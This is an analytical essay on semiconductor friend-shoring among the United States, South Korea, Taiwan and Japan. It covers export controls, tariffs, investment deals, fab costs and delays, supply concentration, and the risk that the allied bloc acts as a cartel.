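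The new arrangement lets the plants keep running but not upgrade. Memory makers cut their costs by moving to a new generation of chips every couple of years, so a plant that cannot do so will eventually make chips that few customers will buy at the price. Washington intends this result, but for South Korea it means that an ally is gradually destroying the value of factories that South Korean companies bought or built before the controls existed.

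### Taiwan and the silicon shield

Taiwan worries mainly about its own defence. Many Taiwanese believe that their chip industry protects them from a Chinese attack, an idea that the journalist Craig Addison named the "silicon shield" around 2000. China's electronics factories need Taiwanese chips, so an invasion would damage China's economy. The United States also needs them, so it would have a strong reason to come to Taiwan's aid. President Tsai Ing-wen used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021.

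This puts Taiwan at odds with friend-shoring, even when production moves to countries it has good relations with. American officials see a leading-edge fab in Arizona as insurance against the loss of Taiwan, while Taiwanese voters see it as reducing what the United States would lose if it abandoned Taiwan. Both views can be correct, so better communication between the two governments won't remove the problem. Critics in Taiwan joke that TSMC is turning into "ASMC", with an A for American.

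The "silicon shield", the protection from invasion that Taiwan is thought to get from its chip industry, may be weaker than its proponents think. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, and a leadership willing to go to war would probably accept a chip shortage too. No one can test the theory either, because the absence of an invasion has many other possible explanations. But Taiwan can be unsure that the shield works and still want a lot in return for giving up part of it.

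Taiwan has rejected American demands to move large shares of chip production to the United States. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips that America needs. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that its negotiators had never agreed to such a split and would not. In January 2026 Lutnick spoke of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng said this was impossible because the industry depends on a network of suppliers that took decades to develop.

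Even so, Taiwan has agreed to build a lot in the United States. Under the trade deal of January 2026, its companies are to invest $250 billion there, and its government is to back another $250 billion with credit guarantees. Taiwan's counter-offer is to add American capacity but keep research and the first production of each new generation on the island. Officials there describe an "N-2" rule, under which fabs abroad should run at least two generations behind the best process at home.

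### Why Japan is readier, and where it stops

Japan has been the most willing of the three, partly because it has less to lose. Its companies had about half of the world chip market in the late 1980s and have about a tenth today. It has few leading-edge fabs and can expect to gain some from a policy of spreading production among friendly countries. The government has subsidised a TSMC fab in Kumamoto and Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker developing leading-edge chips with IBM technology. Japanese suppliers of machines and chemicals can also sell to a new fab in Arizona or Texas as easily as to one at home. Japan is also a treaty ally of the United States and has its own territorial dispute with China.

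The resistance starts when controls would make those suppliers lose their Chinese customers. Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese equipment maker, earned more than 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024. Japan accepted equipment controls in 2023, but it has been reluctant to stop Japanese engineers from servicing machines that China already owns. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing, and that Toyota feared for its supply of critical minerals. That threat now looks more credible because China's exports of controlled goods to Japan fell sharply in early 2026.

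### Rivals with long memories

These governments would also be cooperating on behalf of companies that compete with one another. TSMC and Samsung both sell foundry services. In late 2022, TSMC had 58.5% of that market and Samsung had 15.8%, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. TSMC's share had reached 70.3% by 2025. In memory, Samsung competes with the American company Micron, which is expanding in high-bandwidth memory with CHIPS Act support. AMRO reports projections that Micron will have 20–25% of capacity.

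Rivalry makes even modest cooperation awkward. A joint system to warn of shortages, for instance, would need data on each company's chip stocks, buyers and spare capacity, which competitors could use to set prices or win over customers. A similar problem arose in 2021, when the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for data on inventories and customers during the pandemic shortage. Samsung and TSMC responded but withheld details about individual customers.

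The institute found that many South Koreans saw Chip 4 as an attempt to take advantage of their country's technology. It cites a poll by the newspaper *Dong-a Ilbo* and a government ministry in which 82.6% said American semiconductor policy should take account of the interests of South Korea and other allies. People could agree with such a broad statement without opposing Chip 4, but the result suggests that few voters would have rewarded a president for joining enthusiastically.

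South Korea also has experience of a friend restricting supplies. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan put export controls on three materials that South Korean companies need for chips and displays: fluorinated polyimide, photoresists and high-purity hydrogen fluoride. The two governments settled the matter in 2023, but AMRO says South Korea remains highly dependent on imports of these materials. Yellen's definition of a friend included freedom from geopolitical tension, and that test is hard to apply when one of America's closest allies has restricted another's access to chip materials.

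Relations between South Korea and Taiwan are limited, though not hostile. Seoul switched its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1992, which many older Taiwanese remember as a betrayal. The institute saw Chip 4 as a rare chance for officials from the two sides to meet, which may have been one of its more useful features.

### Whether Washington wants the factories for itself

Allied governments and companies often complain that the United States talks about trusted partners but wants the fabs at home. US tariffs are the obvious evidence to check.

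The chip tariff in force is narrow. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% duty on certain advanced processors under Section 232, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exempt uses, including American data centres, which would otherwise have borne most of the cost. The president reserved the right to extend the duty to other chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips. A Commerce Department review of the data centre exemption was due on 1 July, but the department had not published it by late August.

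The threatened tariff is much broader. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports Lutnick as saying that a general duty on semiconductors is coming and that companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States will be exempt. The deal with Taiwan already works this way. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in America, it may import up to 2.5 times that fab's planned capacity free of the chip duty, and up to 1.5 times once the fab is finished. A company that expands in Japan or South Korea instead gets no such allowance. On this evidence, it is fair to complain that the tariff system rewards reshoring but not friend-shoring.

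The investment deals also favor the United States. Japan promised $550 billion for projects there in 2025, with semiconductors among the listed sectors, and South Korea promised $350 billion. According to Wang (2026), in *US chip investment push puts ownership at center*, $200 billion of the South Korean sum goes through a state investment mechanism, and by September 2026 American negotiators were pressing for more chip plants as the first project neared selection. Both countries received lower general tariffs in return, but neither deal directs comparable American money to fabs in Asia.

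#### The dispute over South Korea's own cluster

The clearest case is the American objection to new factories in South Korea. In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung presented a plan for Samsung and SK Hynix to build four fabs in the south-west of the country for KRW800 trillion, or about $580 billion. The plan is close to a textbook example of friend-shoring, because a trusted ally would make more of the memory that AI companies need on its own territory. But by August, American officials had complained informally. *US voices first complaint over South Korea's KRW800 trillion chip cluster* (Chen, 2026) attributes this to frustration that Seoul was backing projects at home while moving slowly on its commitments in America.

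The complaint became official in November. The US Trade Representative had investigated 14 economies for excess manufacturing capacity under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, and its report cited the cluster's faster permits and state-supported power and water supply. *美, 호남 반도체 클러스터 지목…'과잉생산 관세' 韓 산업계 새 변수* (박, 권 and 황, 2026) reports that the office proposed a tariff of up to 15% on South Korean goods, including existing duties, and said it could rise to 25% if talks failed. Chips would be exempt because Section 232 already covers them, so the tariff would fall on other exporters, including some outside the semiconductor industry.

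US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer argues that South Korean support adds supply without any real increase in demand. His office also attributes the country's dominance in memory (more than 70% of the DRAM market and 51% of NAND) partly to state help. Seoul replied that companies' own decisions and market demand drive production, and that it would defend the 15% ceiling while keeping its industrial policies (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). An industry source quoted by 박 and colleagues pointed out that memory is currently scarce and that the United States also supports chip investment, in Texas and Arizona.

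Greer's concern about the memory cycle is reasonable. Prices swing sharply, companies tend to build during booms, and NAND prices had already begun to fall in November. But the risk of overcapacity applies equally to a memory plant in New York, and the administration was trying to attract one at the time.

#### The New York plant and the Dalian licences

That plant belonged to Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, which planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND fabs in Marcy, New York. To help pay for them, SK Hynix wanted to produce more at Dalian, which required American machines. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that Solidigm's executives met Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, in late August and found them excited about the investment. But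 after nearly ten meetings with the Commerce Department, Kessler still held that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade plants or expand capacity. It adds that the Treasury, which would have had to waive restrictions on American investment in China, waited to see what Commerce would do.

SK Hynix argued that it would only be filling an existing empty cleanroom, not building a new fab. That is true of the building, but installing machines there would add capacity, which the bureau had said in August 2025 it would not license. The department never formally refused the licences, but it had not granted them by 4 December. Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reported that Solidigm dropped the New York plan that day. One source said the weakening NAND market had also played a part. A spokesperson for New York's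 governor, Kathy Hochul, blamed the Trump administration for failing to clear a path for the investment.

This episode is evidence against the simplest version of the allies' complaint, that Washington cares only about getting factories. If it did, it would have granted the licences. Kessler instead put the controls on China first and gave up a very large American investment. That is little comfort to South Korean companies, which face demands both to comply with the controls and to build plants in the United States. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that in the same week President Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry.

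### What Beijing objects to and what it can do

China publicly objects that the United States is splitting up a global industry for its own benefit. Commenting on Chip 4 in 2022, Chinese officials said supply-chain arrangements should be open and exclude no one. When Washington withdrew validated end-user status, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused it of selfishness and of using export controls as a tool, and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. Beijing also courts the South Korean firms directly. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) quotes the state-run *Global Times* as saying the New York dispute was "leaving South Korea to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost". The newspaper has an obvious interest in making this claim, though many in Seoul would agree with it.

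China's own record weakens its case for open trade. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China because the company had provided the land. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips. In January 2026 it imposed controls on exports to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a threat that could justify using force under Japanese law.

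None of these measures punished a country for attending a Chip 4 meeting, and China largely spared South Korean chips in the missile dispute because its electronics factories needed them. That need still protects high-bandwidth memory, but it protects NAND less because Chinese buyers can increasingly turn to Yangtze Memory. Beijing can also put pressure on the fabs in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian, which depend on local permits, power and workers and cannot be moved if relations deteriorate.

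### What the allies have agreed to

Even so, the three governments have gone further than their public hesitation suggests. Examples include the Pax Silica texts, Japan's equipment controls and Taiwan's decision in June 2025 to add Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its export control list. Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply either company.

SK Hynix broke ground in August 2026 on its $4 billion packaging plant in Indiana, where it aims to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory from the second half of 2029. On 4 December Trump and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, broke ground on the company's latest expansion in Arizona.

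Nearly all of the costly commitments are bilateral. Each government has bargained alone with Washington over a tariff rate, an investment sum or a list of machines, where it can see what it is giving up and what it gets. Bargaining separately also sets the partners against one another. AMRO notes that South Korea's deal includes a promise that its terms on chips will be no worse than those the United States offers to major competitors. The most important of these competitors is Taiwan.

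## What it costs and how far production can move

The fabs that these bargains bring to Arizona, Texas and Kumamoto cost more to build and run than fabs in Taiwan, and several are late. Critics of friend-shoring therefore complain that it costs more than the added security is worth, and that it moves too little production, too slowly, to help in a crisis. For AI processors, the evidence supports the complaint about scale and speed much better than the complaint about cost.

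### Estimates for the whole economy

The best-known cost estimate covers trade in general. Javorcik, Kitzmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Economic costs of friendshoring*, sorted 181 countries into blocs and calculated what would happen to each economy if trade between the blocs became 20% more expensive. In the main version, detailed in their 2023 working paper, one bloc consists of the 141 countries that voted at the United Nations in March 2022 to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the other consists of the remaining 40.

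Each industry in the model uses labour and inputs from other industries, and buys each input from several countries. If Chinese components become more expensive, a carmaker can switch to Japanese ones fairly easily, but it can hardly replace components with steel. Higher costs therefore spread from one industry to the next.

Losses are smaller if the extra 20% is a tariff, because the importing country keeps the revenue. Countries then lose between 0.1% and 2.3% of GDP. If the extra 20% comes from sanctions, licences or paperwork, nobody collects the money, so losses range from 0.6% to 4.6% and world output falls by 1.3%. The paper's headline figure of 4.7% is Morocco's loss in a variant that exempts refined fuel. Countries that trade heavily with both sides lose most, including Kazakhstan, which has since joined Pax Silica. In versions with a neutral group, a few neutral countries gain,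 by at most 0.8%.

Another scenario, closer to American chip policy, raises trade costs only between China and the countries that condemned the invasion. China loses 1.5% of GDP and East Asia 1%, while south-east Asia gains 0.2% by replacing some Chinese exports. The economists designed it to imitate China's pandemic lockdowns, but the calculation is the same for a deliberate barrier.

These results do not estimate what Chip 4 would cost. The model has only 16 broad industries, so it cannot separate chips from other electrical and optical equipment. It also cannot represent new trading relationships, factory moves or transfers of know-how, which are the main things friend-shoring is supposed to achieve for chips. These omissions probably lead it to overstate the long-run cost. But the model also lets workers change industries freely, so it understates the difficulty of the first few years.

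The larger omission is that Javorcik and colleagues don't estimate the benefit of friend-shoring, though they accept that it may work as insurance. Suppose a crisis would cost 10% of one year's world output and friend-shoring would prevent half of that loss. At a cost of 1.3% a year, friend-shoring would pay for itself only if such a crisis happened about once every four years. Few people expect that, so the estimate is a good argument against dividing the whole world economy into blocs. It is a much weaker argument against a policy limited to chips, which would cost far less and protect a product that many other industries need.

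*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz 2026) models the benefit but does not estimate its size. In this theory, a rival threatens to cut off trade to extract a concession. The threat is worth more if shortages would anger voters and other suppliers are unreliable. Kranz derives the least restrictive supply target that would make the threat useless, then proposes a market to meet it. Importers of strategic goods would have to hand in a certificate for each unit, and exporters would earn one for each unit they sell abroad. A country that wants to make at least 80% of what it uses would auction extra certificates for the other 20%. Imports from a reliable ally could need fewer certificates, which would give buyers a price incentive to friend-shore.

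In Kranz's two-country example, the certificates meet the production target while every product is still traded. When the countries set tariffs and subsidies separately, they can reach the same target, but trade stops in at least half of the products. The economic cost of security therefore depends heavily on the policy governments choose. The American mix of tariffs, subsidies and separate deals is closer to the second, more expensive approach.

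### Finding another supplier

*Structural Consequences of Policy-Based Interventions on the Global Supply Chain Network* (Karbevska, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) uses a simulation to test whether companies could find friendly suppliers at all. The researchers mapped 18,833 companies in the electric vehicle supply chain, applied a rule about where companies may buy, and searched for a permitted replacement for each supplier that broke it. They counted a supplier as irreplaceable if no company in the permitted area made its product.

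Friend-shoring among a group of close American allies that includes South Korea and Taiwan left 367 irreplaceable products, compared with 831 under reshoring, where each country buys only at home. When the researchers added medium-risk countries to the group, the friend-shoring number fell to 256, which supports Yellen's preference for many partners and the wide membership of Pax Silica. Friend-shoring also increased the number of cross-border links, because companies often needed several new suppliers to replace one old one.

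Under the mildest policy, companies kept their suppliers in China and other high-risk countries but added a second source elsewhere. This policy did best by far, with only 21 products lacking an alternative. A backup supplier is therefore usually available, but cutting off high-risk suppliers completely is much harder. Taiwan had the most companies without an alternative, at 65.

These are extreme cases by design, and the data are about cars. The simulation includes no prices, no limits on how much a replacement supplier can produce and no losses from a crisis. It also includes only today's companies, so a new refinery or fab could not reduce the count. Chips would probably look worse than car parts, because some steps have only one or two suppliers worldwide.

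### What a wafer costs outside Taiwan

TSMC does not publish the cost of a wafer at each site. In 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that a new American fab would cost about 30% more over ten years than one in Taiwan or South Korea, and they attributed much of the gap to government incentives. In July 2025 Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, a TSMC customer, said that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more.

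The newest evidence comes from TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, who said in a 2026 earnings call transcribed by AllMind that new overseas fabs would reduce the company's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. The cost gap this implies between overseas and Taiwanese fabs depends on how much of TSMC's revenue the overseas fabs bring in. If they brought in 10% and charged Taiwanese prices, a loss of 2.5 points would mean that their costs were about 80% higher than in Taiwan. At 20% of revenue, the gap would be about 40%. Some of this gap is temporary, because a new fab bears the full cost of its machines before it is busy.

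TSMC can easily afford the extra cost of its overseas fabs for now. Its gross margin rose from 58.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 67.7% a year later, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), although TSMC (2025) reported that the Arizona fab had begun to reduce it by the earlier quarter. Huang expected the launch of 2-nanometre chips, the company's newest generation, to lower the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, at least as much as the overseas fabs. TSMC still made a record profit in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

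There is no comparable public figure for Japan. The Japanese government plans to give TSMC up to 1.2 trillion yen (about $7.7 billion) for its two Kumamoto fabs. A subsidy of that size suggests a considerable disadvantage but doesn't measure it.

When wafers become more expensive, the price of an AI processor needs to rise by a much smaller percentage to cover the increase. The percentage rise in the processor's production cost equals the wafer's share of that cost multiplied by the wafer premium. Suppose, for illustration, that the wafer accounts for 10% of the cost and an American wafer costs 30% more. The processor then costs 3% more to make, assuming the other costs, mostly memory, packaging and testing, stay the same. If the designer sells the processor for four times what it costs to make, a price increase of less than 1% would cover the difference.

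If the wafer makes up half the cost of a simple car chip, a 30% premium on the wafer raises the chip's cost by 15%, and carmakers bargain hard over small sums. Friend-shoring adds the smallest percentage to the cost of the most advanced chips, where the main constraint is how quickly companies can build plants.

### What the new plants make

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips, a generation that AI processors use. TSMC planned to open it in 2024, postponed it to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and then began volume production in late 2024. In 2020, TSMC planned for the fab to process 20,000 wafers a month, while each of its largest sites in Taiwan can process more than 100,000. Taiwan News reported that the Arizona subsidiary's profit fell by 99% in one quarter of 2025, to NT$41 million ($1.3 million). *TSMC's Arizona expansion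 moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the fab was increasing its output and contributing to profits again.

TSMC has finished building its second Arizona fab and is installing equipment for 3-nanometre chips, but production has not begun. On the company's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei moved the start of volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027, which is earlier than the 2028 date TSMC had once set but later than its first target of 2026. By the time it starts, Taiwan will have been making the next generation of chips for well over a year. Equipment for the third fab is due in September 2027, so if the third fab follows the second's timetable, it could start production in the second half of 2028.

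Samsung hoped to open its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2024. In September, Lee (2026) reported in *US, Japan emerge as Korean chipmakers' production bases amid AI boom* that production should begin by the end of 2026, and that the fab is expected to make a 2-nanometre processor for Tesla, among other products. SK Hynix's packaging plant in Indiana, first planned for 2028, is now due to begin mass production in the third quarter of 2029.

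TSMC's project in Kumamoto has gone more smoothly. Its first fab there opened on schedule at the end of 2024 and makes older chips for cars, cameras and industrial machines. It was designed for about 55,000 wafers a month. The fab is useful protection against another shortage like the one that stopped car production during the pandemic, but not against a shortage of AI processors. TSMC also plans 3-nanometre production in Japan, which would help with those.

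Planned American chip production is much larger than present output. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment and raised the planned number of Arizona fabs to 12, according to *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026). The Trump administration wants American fabs to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the time the president's term ends in January 2029. On the current timetable, TSMC would by then have at most three Arizona fabs in production, with the third just starting.

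Staffing remains a difficulty. Cheng (2026) writes in *Rebuilding the American edge* that the Arizona project shows how complicated it is to restore technical expertise the United States lost long ago. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) notes that Taiwan's industry has more than 300 companies close together and a steady supply of specialised workers. The first Arizona fab reportedly produces a high share of usable chips, so American workers can evidently do the job, but training enough of them for 12 fabs will take years. Taiwan may also find it harder to keep sending engineers because of its falling birth rate and its own labour shortages.

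### Packaging, memory and materials

TSMC's Arizona fab produced its first wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, but they still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging before they could become finished processors. TSMC was applying in January for a permit to build a packaging plant in Arizona, Focus Taiwan reported. Until American packaging plants can handle the volume, a blockade of Taiwan would also halt production of many processors whose wafers are made in Arizona.

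High-bandwidth memory has a similar problem. SK Hynix will package it in Indiana but make the memory wafers in South Korea, so the new plant will move only the last stage of production. The company's latest memory also depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes the base die, the chip at the bottom of each stack.

China is still strongest in raw materials. The Stimson Center says Chinese companies are almost the only suppliers of gallium and germanium, two elements used in semiconductors, and that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Mines in friendly countries would not be enough, because China also dominates refining. Japan has spent 15 years building a supply of rare earths outside China, and its experience suggests that new fabs will open well before their materials are free of Chinese control.

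Supplies from friendly countries can also be disrupted. Qatar, a member of Pax Silica, produces 34% of the world's helium, which fabs need. The war in Iran forced Qatar to halt production in 2026, and chipmakers felt the shortage within weeks.

### The concentration inside the coalition

The supply chain's most serious weakness is its dependence on Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, by the Stimson Center's estimate. A standard measure of such concentration is the sum of each location's squared share of production, which is 1 if everything comes from one place and falls as production spreads out.

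If Taiwan makes 90% of a type of chip and one other place makes 10%, the index is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If Taiwan's share fell to 70%, with the United States making 20% and Japan 10%, the index would be 0.54. That is an improvement, but losing Taiwan would still remove 70% of supply.

Now suppose the other 10% is in China and all of it moves to Japan. The index stays at 0.82. Buyers are safer from Chinese export bans, but an earthquake, blockade or war in Taiwan would do as much damage as before.

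The index also doesn't account for differences in safety between locations or for the fact that fabs aren't interchangeable. A chip design has to fit a particular manufacturing process, so a customer can't simply move an order from TSMC to Samsung when a fab closes.

Taiwan's share will probably fall slowly, which is good news for a government that relies on the "silicon shield". Wei said in October that TSMC would build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. If the plants were the same size, about 70% of the new capacity would be in Taiwan. Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economy minister, counted 16 plants under construction or planned there in July, and said the United States could never match that number, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

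Chip supply also seems to be at risk from more than hostile governments. Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, lists shortages caused by the pandemic, Japan's 2011 earthquake, a poor forecast by Intel in 2000, American restrictions on Japanese memory in 1998 and the computer boom of the mid-1990s. None of these shortages began with a Chinese embargo, and spare capacity and larger stocks would have helped in most of them, wherever the fabs were.

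### Whether the bloc could act as a cartel

A group that controls so much of an industry could also abuse its position. In *The U.S. and its allies want to bring the entire chip supply* (2024), the South Korean law professor Jaemin Lee compares Chip 4 to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. He says the four economies account for 84% of chip design, 77% of manufacturing equipment and 99% of memory chips. If their governments jointly decided who makes what and where it goes, he argues, the companies would become something like a multinational state enterprise, with less competition and less innovation. Companies that coordinated their plans at a government's request could also face antitrust cases in the EU or China.

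No public account of Chip 4 or Pax Silica describes an agreement like OPEC's, whose members set production targets to influence the price of oil. The four governments are paying companies to add capacity, which tends to lower prices. Their companies are rivals and have been reluctant to share even basic data with officials. An agreement to keep memory chip prices high would also send customers to Chinese producers.

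Lee's warning about coordination still deserves attention. Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices, so the industry can collude without government help. In pressing South Korea over its new fabs, the United States is also urging a fellow member to build less.

TSMC already holds most of the market power in leading-edge chips, and its gross margin of 67.7% does not depend on Chip 4. If friend-shoring helped Samsung, Intel or Japan's Rapidus become a credible alternative, buyers would have more choice. So far, though, much of the new leading-edge capacity outside Taiwan also belongs to TSMC.
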